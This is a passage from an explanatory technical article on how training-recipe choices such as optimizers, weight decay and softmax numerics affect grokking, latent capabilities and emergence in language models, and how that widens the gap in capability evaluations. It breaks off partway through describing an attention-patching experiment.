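# Training-recipe changes that unlock latent AI capabilities, and the evaluation gap they create

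## What are training recipes, latent capabilities and the evaluation gap?

A training recipe is everything about how a developer trains an AI model apart from the data and the amount of computation, or compute. It includes the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's internal numbers after each batch of examples), the schedule for the size of those adjustments, and many smaller settings. Developers build language models in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning then adapts the base model to particular tasks. Researchers have mostly judged recipes by how quickly they reduce prediction errors during pretraining. There is now reason to think a recipe can also affect which abilities a model has and how readily later training brings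 them out. This matters for tests for dangerous capabilities, which examine one model from one recipe, and for laws that single out models by training compute.

Changing a single setting can produce the effect. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) compared versions of OLMo-2, an open language model, that each had 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and were trained on 210 billion tokens of text. The versions differed only in weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. The version with the usual value of 0.1 predicted unseen text best, with a loss of 2.6088 (lower is better), compared with 2.6208 at 0.3 and 2.7064 at 1.0. Average accuracy on five standard benchmarks fell in the same order, from 61% to 60% to 56%. But after Han and colleagues fine-tuned the models on six collections of worked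 reasoning problems, in subjects from mathematics to medicine, the 0.3 version did best of these three and the 0.1 version did worst.

That comparison is imperfect because the 0.1 model came from an earlier study, while Han and colleagues trained the others. But they also trained a full set of the same model on 30 billion tokens. In that set, the loss was lowest at a weight decay of 0.6, while the fine-tuned results were best at 1.0. For the largest model they tried, with 4 billion parameters, however, 1.0 was the best of three values for both loss and fine-tuned results.

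### Loss, gradients and two optimizers

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is $e^{\text{loss}}$, so a loss of 2.6088 corresponds to a perplexity of 13.6 and a loss of 2.7064 to 15.0. A perplexity of 13.6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 13.6 tokens. The 0.3 model above therefore predicted only slightly worse than the 0.1 model, while the 1.0 model was clearly worse.

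Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient $G$ records, for each weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The simplest optimizer moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t G_t$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. If the loss formed a single smooth bowl over all possible weights, every sensible optimizer would reach the bottom, and the choice of optimizer would affect only how long that took. A neural network's loss has many low points, and different optimizers can lead to different ones. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) distinguish the functions a network can represent from those that training can reach. In one of their tiny experiments, a network learned handwritten digits two at a time. With Adam,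 a standard optimizer, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, while with Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer, it kept some of its accuracy on earlier pairs. They offer such cases more as thought experiments than as proof, and the results alone provide little evidence about large language models.

For years the default optimizer for language models was AdamW. It keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

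$$M_t = \beta_1 M_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)G_t, \qquad V_t = \beta_2 V_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)G_t^2$$

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t \frac{\hat M_t}{\sqrt{\hat V_t}+\epsilon} - \eta_t \lambda W_t$$

The squaring, root and division apply to each entry separately, and the hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. Averaging smooths out the noise between batches. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat V_t}$ gives a weight with small gradients roughly as large a step as a weight with big ones. The last term is weight decay, with strength $\lambda$. AdamW keeps it apart from the gradient step because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, if the decay went through the same division, it would be weaker for the weights whose gradients vary most.

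Muon, which Jordan and colleagues proposed in 2024, treats a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. Any matrix splits into $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, a sum of separate directions, each with a strength (its singular value) listed in $\Sigma$. Muon computes this for the running average of the gradient, keeps the directions and sets all the strengths to 1:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t UV^\top$$

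A two-by-two case shows the difference. Suppose the averaged gradient is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has strength 9 along the direction $(1,1)$ and strength 1 along $(1,-1)$. Plain gradient descent would move the weights nine times as far along the first as along the second. Muon replaces $M$ with

$$UV^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has strength 1 along both. Adam, on its very first step, divides each entry by its own size and gets a matrix of four ones. That matrix has strength 2 along $(1,1)$ and zero along $(1,-1)$, so the weaker direction gets no update at all.

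The example somewhat exaggerates Adam's weakness, because Adam's averages soften this effect after the first step. Adam's behavior also depends on how the directions line up with individual weights. For example, if $M$ were diagonal with entries 9 and 1, Adam's first step would match Muon's. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result for a one-layer model that stores facts. In this model, Muon learns common and rare facts at nearly the same rate however the facts are encoded. A simplified Adam does so for some encodings, but for others its weakest direction is at most a quarter as strong as its strongest.

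Splitting up a large matrix exactly at every step would be slow, so practical versions of Muon use the Newton–Schulz iteration. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) describes this as applying a polynomial repeatedly to push each singular value towards 1. With the coefficients in *Muon* (2025), which compares Muon with AdamW, each round turns a singular value $s$ into $3.4445s - 4.7750s^3 + 2.0315s^5$. After an initial rescaling, the example matrix has singular values of 0.99 and 0.11. Five rounds bring them to about 0.70 and 0.75, which are only roughly equal but no longer differ by a factor of nine.

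Muon's raw updates also need to be scaled up. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the typical entry of a Muon update is $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the longer side of the matrix, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for AdamW. When $n$ is 4,096, that is 1/64, so developers multiply the update by 13 or more to match AdamW. A "Muon model" is also trained partly with AdamW. *MeqMuon* (2026) notes that Muon updates only the weight matrices of the hidden layers, while AdamW handles the token embeddings, the output layer and the one-dimensional parameters. Large commercial training runs, including those for Kimi K2 and GLM-5, have used this combination.

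### Normalization, schedules and weight decay

Signals inside a deep network tend to grow or shrink as they pass from layer to layer. Normalization rescales them. RMSNorm divides a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers by its typical size and multiplies by a learned gain $g$:

$$y_i = g_i \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2 + \epsilon}}$$

With a gain of 1, the vectors $(3,4)$ and $(30,40)$ both become about $(0.85, 1.13)$. LayerNorm, the older method, also subtracts the mean first. Query-key normalization applies the same idea within attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. Attention scores each pair of tokens by multiplying a "query" vector with a "key" vector, and in large models these scores can grow until training becomes unstable. Applying RMSNorm with a gain of 1 to both vectors keeps the usual score from exceeding $\sqrt{d}$, or about 11 for vectors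 with 128 entries.

The learning-rate schedule usually begins with a warmup, in which the rate climbs from near zero so that early, unreliable gradients do little damage. Han and colleagues used the first tenth of training for warmup, and *Muon* used between 0.5% and 2%. The rate later comes down again, which lets the weights settle. In the 30-billion-token runs it fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, while in the 210-billion-token runs it stayed at the peak for a long stretch and then dropped to zero. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that the ranking of two optimizers can flip while the learning rate is falling, so comparing them partway through a run may identify the wrong one as better.

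Weight decay controls how long a model's weights carry traces of old updates. Each step removes a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of every weight, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, so the weights become a running average over roughly the last $1/(\eta\lambda)$ updates. Han and colleagues' long runs had a peak learning rate of 0.0004 and took about 100,000 steps. At that rate, the average covers 25,000 steps, a quarter of the run, with a weight decay of 0.1, and only 2,500 steps with a weight decay of 1.0. Weight decay also increases the effect of each update in layers whose output is normalized, because it keeps their weights small. Doubling such a layer's weights leaves the normalized output unchanged but halves the effect of the next update.

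### Counting compute

The standard estimate of pretraining compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and computing the gradient costs about twice as much again, so 2 plus 4 operations. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that trains on 210 billion tokens therefore needs about $6 \times (1.5 \times 10^9) \times (2.1 \times 10^{11}) \approx 1.9 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or FLOP.

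The formula doesn't include the training recipe, so it gives the same estimate for all of Han and colleagues' long runs, whatever their weight decay. Changing the optimizer does add some computation per step, but Wen and colleagues cite results that put the overhead of matrix-based methods under 10% with good code. These models therefore count the same under a legal threshold set in FLOP.

### Sooner, different, or more from the same weights

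When a new recipe leads to a better score, saying that it made the model more capable can mean three quite different things.

The new recipe may simply have reached the same model sooner, in which case a developer with the old recipe and more compute would have got there too. The best evidence for this reading comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*. They trained models with six optimizers, including Adam and Muon, from the same starting weights and on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate for each. After 10,000 steps, they compared the Adam and Muon models on 20,480 batches of unseen text. Muon's loss was lower by a nearly constant 0.07 on both easy and hard batches. The pattern held for the other optimizers and for larger models of up to 4.5 billion parameters, but changing the training data could break it.

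This is a problem for the idea that optimizers give models different skills, but it doesn't rule it out. Each of those points is an average over a batch, and a rare skill may affect very few tokens. The pattern was also weaker when the test text was scientific papers or computer code, and the models' weights and internal signals grew less alike as training went on.

An earlier result from some of the same researchers looks rather different. Wang and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on questions about more than 200,000 synthetic biographies, in which a few people appeared often and most appeared rarely. Adam and Muon both learned the common people almost perfectly, but Muon did far better on the rare ones. With longer training, Adam might have caught up, which would make this another case of "sooner". In the same study's runs on web text, Muon's final loss was 0.36 lower than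 Adam's, five times the gap that Zhang and colleagues saw after the same number of steps on a slightly smaller model. Part of Muon's lead may therefore have come from a poorly tuned Adam.

A recipe may instead lead to a different model at the same loss. More compute on the old recipe would then not necessarily produce the same abilities, and experiments on grokking, where a network generalizes long after memorizing its training examples, raise the possibility that some recipes miss a skill altogether. Showing such an effect requires comparing models at equal loss, but many studies compare them at equal budgets. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, for example, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that, on equal budgets, a small language model used more independent directions in its internal signals when trained with Muon than with Adam (an "effective rank"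 of 16.0 against 11.1). The Muon models also had lower perplexity after identical fine-tuning, but this may only reflect a lower loss before fine-tuning. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports a similar advantage and attributes it mainly to the lower loss that models with some Muon training already had at the end of pretraining. Han and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way, since some of their models did better after fine-tuning despite starting from an equal or worse loss.

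Finally, a recipe may get more out of existing weights. This happens after pretraining, by changing the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts or the later training. For example, one of Han and colleagues' scoring methods gives a model a single try at each question. Another gives the same weights sixteen tries and counts the question as solved if any of them is right. Much recent progress is of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, observes that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training techniques and from extra compute when models are used.

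These effects can occur together. In the weight-decay case, the pretraining recipe produced different weights, but the models' advantage appeared only after fine-tuning.

### Latent capability, elicitation and the evaluation gap

A latent capability is an ability that a model does not show in ordinary use but that better prompting or a little further training brings out. Elicitation means bringing out such abilities with whatever combination of prompts, tools and fine-tuning works best.

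"Little" is imprecise, because enough training will teach a model almost anything, so it helps to state how much compute the training took. Han and colleagues' largest fine-tuning set had 395,000 examples of at most 2,048 tokens, and three passes through it come to no more than 2.4 billion tokens, or about 1.2% of the 210 billion in the long pretraining runs. A modest organization with access to the weights could obtain an ability that takes 1% of the original compute to bring out. It is less clear whether the model already had the ability. Han and colleagues speak of plasticity, a model's readiness to learn something new, and their experiments cannot fully separate an existing skill from an aptitude for learning it. For someone worried about misuse, I think this distinction matters less than how much compute the ability takes to obtain.

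The evaluation gap, as it concerns training recipes, is the difference between what testers measure and what was within reach:

$$\text{gap} = S_{\text{best}} - S_{\text{test}}$$

$S_{\text{test}}$ is the score the testers obtained. $S_{\text{best}}$ is the highest score anyone could get, either from the same model with better elicitation or from another model with the same data and compute but a different recipe. Testers can narrow the part of the gap between these scores that comes from weak elicitation by working harder on the model they are testing, but that work cannot reveal what a different recipe would have produced.

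Policy documents often use "evaluation gap" more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to mean that performance on tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk", and *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, follows that usage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. With training recipes, the concern is instead that a test result is too low.

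## Can the recipe decide whether a skill appears at all?

In small networks trained on arithmetic, the recipe can decide whether a skill appears at all. Researchers have found pairs of recipes that use the same data and number of steps, where one network learns a rule and the other only memorizes its examples. In many of these cases, though, the second network learns the rule too if it trains for longer. There is little evidence so far of anything similar in language models.

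The usual test is modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, 60 + 50 is 13, because 110 is 13 more than 97. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, trains on some of the sums and is then tested on the others. A network that has only memorized the training sums scores about 1% on the rest, which is chance, while one that has found the rule scores 100%.

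In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on half of all divisions modulo 97. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but it made very little progress on the held-out examples until step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of those right. The researchers called this delayed generalization "grokking".

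On a related task, combining permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues gave each optimizer 100,000 steps. Every network memorized the training set, but how much it generalized varied widely with the recipe. Weight decay had the largest effect, more than halving the data the network needed compared with most other changes. The learning rate had to lie within a range of about a factor of ten. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) relate this delayed generalization, or grokking, to the overall size of a network's weights. They produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

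### How rounding can stop learning

The best case for a recipe that blocks a skill comes from Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. The last layer of a network produces one number, a logit $z_k$, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and the loss depends on the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y$$

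The gradient for each logit is $p_k$, minus 1 if $k$ is the correct answer. These gradients add up to zero, so the push up on the correct logit equals the total push down on the others.

Once a network gets every training example right, it can reduce the loss without learning anything more. Suppose there are three possible answers with logits of $(2, 0, 0)$, and the first is correct. Its probability is 79%. Doubling the logits to $(4, 0, 0)$ raises that to 96% without changing the network's choice. In many simple networks, multiplying all the weights by a constant scales the logits in this way. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorization, the updates lined up closely with the direction that scales the weights, especially in the last layer.

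The logits then grow until they reach the limits of computer arithmetic. A standard 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so adding 0.00000003 to 1 gives exactly 1. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give the example of logits $(9, -9, -9)$ where the first answer is correct. Software first subtracts the largest logit from all of them, so the denominator of the softmax becomes

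$$1 + 2e^{-18} \approx 1.00000003$$

which rounds to 1. The correct answer's probability is then exactly 1 and its loss exactly 0.

| | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | $-3.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Computed gradient | 0 | $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ |

The push towards the correct answer has vanished, while the push away from the wrong ones remains. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. It occurs when the correct logit exceeds the combined weight of the others by a large enough margin:

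$$m = z_y - \log\sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j}$$

Barron and colleagues put the limit at about 16.6 for 32-bit numbers, 36.7 for 64-bit numbers and 5.5 for bf16, a 16-bit format common in AI training. The example has a margin of 17.3.

Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 40% of all additions modulo 113, without weight decay. With the ordinary softmax, it memorized those additions and stayed at chance on the others. With larger training sets, networks began to generalize but stopped improving when collapse set in. This happened later with 64-bit arithmetic than with 32-bit. They also removed the correct answers' gradients by hand from a network that was partway through generalizing. It stopped improving too, which is good evidence that the missing gradient causes the stall.

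They had two remedies. StableMax replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows far more slowly:

$$p_k = \frac{s(z_k)}{\sum_j s(z_j)}, \qquad s(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \dfrac{1}{1-x} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

For logits of $(9, -9, -9)$, the values of $s$ are 10, 0.1 and 0.1. The correct answer gets a probability of 98%, which leaves a loss of 0.02 and a usable gradient. This change alone allowed the network that had been stuck at chance on 40% of the additions to generalize.

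The other remedy, ⊥Grad, leaves the softmax alone and removes the part of each update that merely rescales the weights $\theta$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\left(\nabla L - \frac{\theta_t^\top \nabla L}{\theta_t^\top \theta_t}\,\theta_t\right)$$

If the weights are $(3, 4)$ and the gradient is $(-1, -0.5)$, the part of the gradient along the weights is $(-0.6, -0.8)$, and the update uses only the remaining $(-0.4, 0.3)$. With this method, a transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 perfectly within 400 steps, with almost no delay after memorization. Weight decay has a similar effect because it shrinks the weights along the same direction, but the delay remains.

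StableMax does more than prevent rounding errors, however. In the example, its gradient for the correct logit is about 0.002, more than 60,000 times the true softmax gradient. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic, which only delays the rounding, wasn't enough to rescue the network trained on 40% of additions. Barron and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They kept the softmax but rearranged the formula for the correct answer's gradient:

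$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} - 1 = -\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The two sides are mathematically equal, but the right side keeps the tiny number $e^{-m}$ in the numerator even when the denominator rounds to 1. On the task $a^2 + b^2$ modulo 97 without weight decay, the standard and repaired versions both reached 61% accuracy on held-out examples. The standard version then dropped to 23%, while the repaired one rose to 85%. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the gap was much smaller, at 94% against 100%. Rounding alone can therefore reduce accuracy substantially, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference between softmax and StableMax.

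Collapse is not always permanent either. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how rounding errors can restart learning. While the gradients are close to zero, Adam's running average of squared gradients shrinks. Eventually the margin on a few examples falls back below the limit and their gradients return. Adam divides them by the square root of the shrunken average and takes a step far larger than usual, about 40 times the usual size in one measurement. The loss spikes and learning resumes. On division modulo 97, each of these spikes came with a jump in held-out accuracy, which reached 100% after 500,000 steps.

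With weight decay, Adam's $\epsilon$, the small constant that keeps it from dividing by zero, can determine whether margins reach the 32-bit limit of 16.6. Barron and colleagues calculate that margins stop growing near $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ gives 18.4, just past the limit, while $10^{-7}$ gives 16.1, so training settles before reaching it.

### Muon's head start

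Changing the optimizer can also make grokking happen earlier. In *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025) compared Muon with AdamW on addition, multiplication, division, exponentiation and greatest common divisors modulo 97, and on whether a 10-bit number has an odd or even number of ones. (Their abstract mentions seven tasks, but they list these six.) They also tried three output functions, softmax, StableMax and sparsemax, the last of which can assign an answer zero probability. On average, Muon first reached 95% accuracy on held-out examples after 102.89 passes through the training data, compared with 153.09 for AdamW.

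This evidence is weaker than it looks. Tveit and colleagues ran several seeds for each combination but don't report the number of runs or the learning rates, and they pool all tasks and output functions into one average. Their p-value of $6 \times 10^{-8}$ is also too small for their t-statistic of 5.02, which can't give a two-sided p-value much below $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for any number of runs.

Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, investigated the source of the speedup by switching two parts of Muon on and off separately: orthogonalization, which evens out the singular values, and scaling by a factor that depends on the matrix's shape. The model was a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of the pairs. The table gives the average number of training steps over five runs.

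| Recipe | First reaches 95% | Stays at 95% or above from |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, five Newton–Schulz rounds | 1,856 | 1,856 |
| Orthogonalization without scaling | 1,744 | 1,744 |
| Scaling without orthogonalization | 3,088 | 4,932 |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 |
| Muon, one Newton–Schulz round | 1,544 | 3,136 |

Orthogonalization accounts for the whole speedup, and scaling adds nothing. But Muon isn't faster on every task. On subtraction, standard Muon needed 8,925 steps on average and failed in one run of five, while AdamW needed 5,850 and never failed. Without scaling, Muon took 6,230 steps, close to AdamW but no faster.

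### What counts as grokked?

The recipes rank differently in the two columns of Wang's table. Muon with a single Newton–Schulz round is the fastest to first cross 95%, but its accuracy often collapses afterwards, so it falls well behind standard Muon on the stricter measure. When Wang tripled the learning rate to 0.003, AdamW crossed 95% first, after 838 steps compared with Muon's 881, but Muon settled sooner, after 6,631 steps compared with AdamW's 7,769.

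The stricter measure has its own problem, because a longer run gives a network more time to fail. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi, 2026) reports on small transformers trained for 100,000 steps on 30% of additions modulo 113. All nine Muon settings reached 95% accuracy and stayed there for five checks in a row, compared with seven of eleven AdamW settings. But all nine Muon settings later fell below 95%, two of them to chance, while three AdamW settings never did. Muon therefore does better if grokking means reaching the threshold, but AdamW does better if it means staying there. AdamW's advantage is uncertain, because when Janati and colleagues repeated one of its three stable settings with five seeds, only one run stayed above 95% throughout.

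*Second-Order Muon Done Right* (2026) reports that a new variant of Muon grokked addition modulo 103 after 290 steps, compared with 2,320 for Muon, and modulo 107 after 220 steps, compared with 4,520. These speedups are uncertain because each optimizer had only one run per modulus, and a network counted as having grokked if it held 99% accuracy for five checks spanning just 40 steps.

The collapses also show that a skill can disappear from a network's answers while most of it is still inside the network. Janati and colleagues captured five failures at the exact update where each happened. After one of these updates, held-out accuracy was 0.93%, so anyone who tested only the network's answers would have concluded that it couldn't add. When they restored the previous version of the last layer and kept the rest of the updated network, accuracy was 100%. They also trained new last layers on the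 training examples alone, and these recovered at least 98% accuracy at the failed checkpoints they selected.

Rounding seems to play a part here too. When Janati and colleagues began calculating the loss more accurately after step 6,000, none of the five runs failed this way again by step 100,000. But all four networks with RMSNorm failed despite the more accurate loss, and new last layers recovered anywhere from 3% to 94%.

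### Later or never

Most of these experiments show that the recipe affects how soon a skill appears, but with a fixed training budget, a delay can look like the skill never appearing. Power and colleagues found that near the smallest workable training set, reducing the share of examples used for training by one percentage point raised the typical time to generalize by 40% to 50%. Five such reductions would multiply the time by between five and eight. A network that generalizes comfortably within its budget when trained on 30% of the examples could therefore seem incapable of generalizing when trained on 25%.

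The AdamW runs of Janati and colleagues show the same pattern. At a learning rate of 0.001, the network grokked at step 8,200 with a weight decay of 3 and at step 52,500 with a weight decay of 1. With a weight decay of 0.1, it hadn't grokked when the run ended at step 100,000, probably because it needed more time. AdamW probably also needed more time in their most striking comparison, where Muon grokked from only 20% of the examples after 15,100 steps and AdamW hadn't when its run ended.

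Softmax collapse is harder to explain as a delay. Once the gradient needed to learn the rule has rounded to zero, more steps don't help unless a chance spike restarts learning. Too much weight decay can also block learning. In one of Prieto and colleagues' tests, a value of 8 kept the network from ever generalizing fully. With neither weight decay nor rounding errors, plain gradient descent would in principle learn the rule eventually, but Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that it would need about $10^{100}$ steps to grok with the usual loss, far more than anyone could run.

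### Is there grokking in real pretraining?

Language models train under quite different conditions. They see most of their training text only about once, so they have little chance to memorize it all and then keep training for a thousand times as long. Developers also normally use weight decay, which prevents the worst of the logit growth.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss became low and stayed low, and compared memorization with scores on mathematics, coding and question-answering benchmarks. Different groups of texts were memorized at different times, and accuracy on related benchmark questions jumped later, with longer delays for harder material, so there was no single moment of grokking.

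Part of this result follows from the method. Li and colleagues grouped benchmark questions by the checkpoint at which the model began always answering them correctly, so each group's accuracy was bound to jump at about that point. The grouping doesn't guarantee a delay between memorization and the jump, but "memorized" is a loose term here, since a text's loss can become low before the model has trained on it. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so it is hard to say how much of the delay comes from pretraining.

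Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) raised that last objection in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, and tested for grokking more directly. They trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and regularly checked whether the models preferred correct sentences, such as "Paula references Robert", to incorrect ones, such as "Paula reference Robert". They then split the sentence pairs by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. In the three main runs, the models reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps earlier on the familiar phrases than on the unfamiliar ones. Random splits of the same size generally didn't produce such lags.

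These five grammatical patterns came from a benchmark with 67 sets of sentences. Muckatira and colleagues left out the sets that the models learned too early or too late to measure, and one that showed no lag. Phrases that occur in the training text are also likely to contain more common words, and random splits don't control for this difference. A lag of a few hundred steps is also small compared with the factor of a thousand in the original grokking experiment. The result is consistent with a modest delay between learning particular phrases and learning the rule behind them.

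Neither study compared recipes, so we can't tell from them whether a different recipe would have given the model a skill it otherwise lacked. The closest evidence is on softmax collapse. Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 110 million parameters and no weight decay, and found that about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero. These were mostly very predictable tokens, such as the end of "example.org". The rounding error therefore does occur in language models, but correcting it unexpectedly made the logits larger. When they calculated the loss with 64-bit numbers, the average logit after 100,000 steps was 498, compared with 183 at 32 bits. They think that in language the uneven frequency of words drives the growth of the logits, and that rounding restrains it.

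StableMax, which worked so well for arithmetic, doesn't carry over to language modelling either. When Prieto and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on Wikipedia articles, the correct next token was among its five best guesses 60% of the time with softmax in the loss and 52% with StableMax. Barron and colleagues, whose own repair keeps the softmax, describe the extreme margins in their experiments as "uncommon in standard large-scale training". But that depends partly on the number format. With 32-bit numbers, a model has to give a token a probability above 99.99999% before the gradient vanishes, but if a developer calculated the loss in bf16, about 99.6% would be enough.

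## How much of emergence is chance?

When a new recipe produces a skill that the old one didn't, the cause may be luck. Every training run starts from random weights and reads its data in a random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. In small models, changing only the seed can determine whether the model has a skill at the end of training. To attribute the skill to the recipe, researchers need to know how often each recipe produces it across many seeds, and they rarely have enough runs to find out.

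The best evidence on small networks comes from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which trained transformers of many sizes on two tasks, with 200 or 250 seeds at each size. In the first task, the networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit ones. In the second, they received two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and had to count from the first to the second. They trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60.

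At many network sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one high and one low. As the networks got larger, the share that scored high rose gradually, but the most common score jumped once high scores outnumbered low ones. Someone who trained only one network at each size could therefore see either a steady climb or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds.

Chance mattered only above a minimum network size. On the counting task, one-layer networks were nearly perfect at the sequence lengths they were trained on but never succeeded on longer ones, whatever their width or seed. But larger networks were not always more likely to succeed. Over one range of widths, a smaller share of the counting networks succeeded as width increased, although the successful ones performed better.

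A failed run may also have learned something else. Zhao and colleagues trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, or move the first one. The rules differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the first rule gives a grammatical question. Of 80 six-layer models, most scored 100% on such sentences, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, so the six-layer models were more consistent individually but differed more from each other.

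### Eighty restarts of one language model

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues simulated it. They took the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, and replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random ones. They then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and practice questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

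Most models scored close to 0% when exam questions made up 5% of the mixture. At 10%, one cluster stayed near 0% and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. A larger, 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 reached that level in every run with only 10% exam questions.

Guessing gives 25% on this exam, so a model near 0% isn't giving valid answers. The main difference between the two clusters is therefore whether the models had learned to answer in the required format. Some of the better models had also recovered part of their knowledge, but these results don't show that the seed determines whether a model knows medicine or law.

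A more basic limit is that all 80 models in the simulation inherited the same pretrained weights in all but the last layers, so the experiment tests how reliably a damaged model relearns a skill. The outcomes of full pretraining runs could vary more, because the runs differ in every layer from the first step, or less, because they don't have to repair a missing layer with a small amount of data. The comparison of mixtures for the 1.5-billion-parameter model also had only 20 seeds per mixture.

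### Learning where to look

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this limit by studying models that others had trained from scratch. It used open Pythia language models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Most of these runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which varied the starting weights and the data order together, so the results can't separate their effects.

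In one test, the prompt contained a sequence that started with 1 and ended with 9, followed by the same sequence without its final 9. A model passed if 9 was its top prediction for the next token. Some of the smaller models never passed in 143,000 training steps, while all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. The models that passed learned the task at quite different times, and larger ones learned it earlier on average.

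Some skills require larger models than others before they succeed reliably. Another prompt mentioned Mary and John, and the model had to work out which of them had received something. At about the size of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, models trained from most seeds still failed. Each of these results also rests on a single prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues compared several versions of the copying prompt, they could include only seven of the ten 410-million-parameter models, because the other three didn't solve every version.

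The skills arrived together with changes in attention. In each attention head, every token spreads a total weight of 1 over itself and the tokens before it, and the head outputs the weighted average of their value vectors:

$$O = SV$$

Here $S$ contains the weights and $V$ the value vectors. Repeating a sequence takes at least two heads. One attends from each token to the token before it, so that the first 9 stores a record that an 8 preceded it. The other attends from the final 8 to that 9 and copies it. Both heads spread their attention roughly evenly before the jump and had these patterns after it. Neither head helps much with this task without the other, which may partly explain why the skill appears so suddenly.

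To test whether attention was what held the models back, Baherwani and colleagues moved attention patterns from one version of a model into an earlier one, a method called patching:

1. They took the first saved checkpoint that passed and the one saved just before it, at most 1,000 steps earlier.
2. They gave the prompt to the later model and recorded the attention weights $S'$ of every head.
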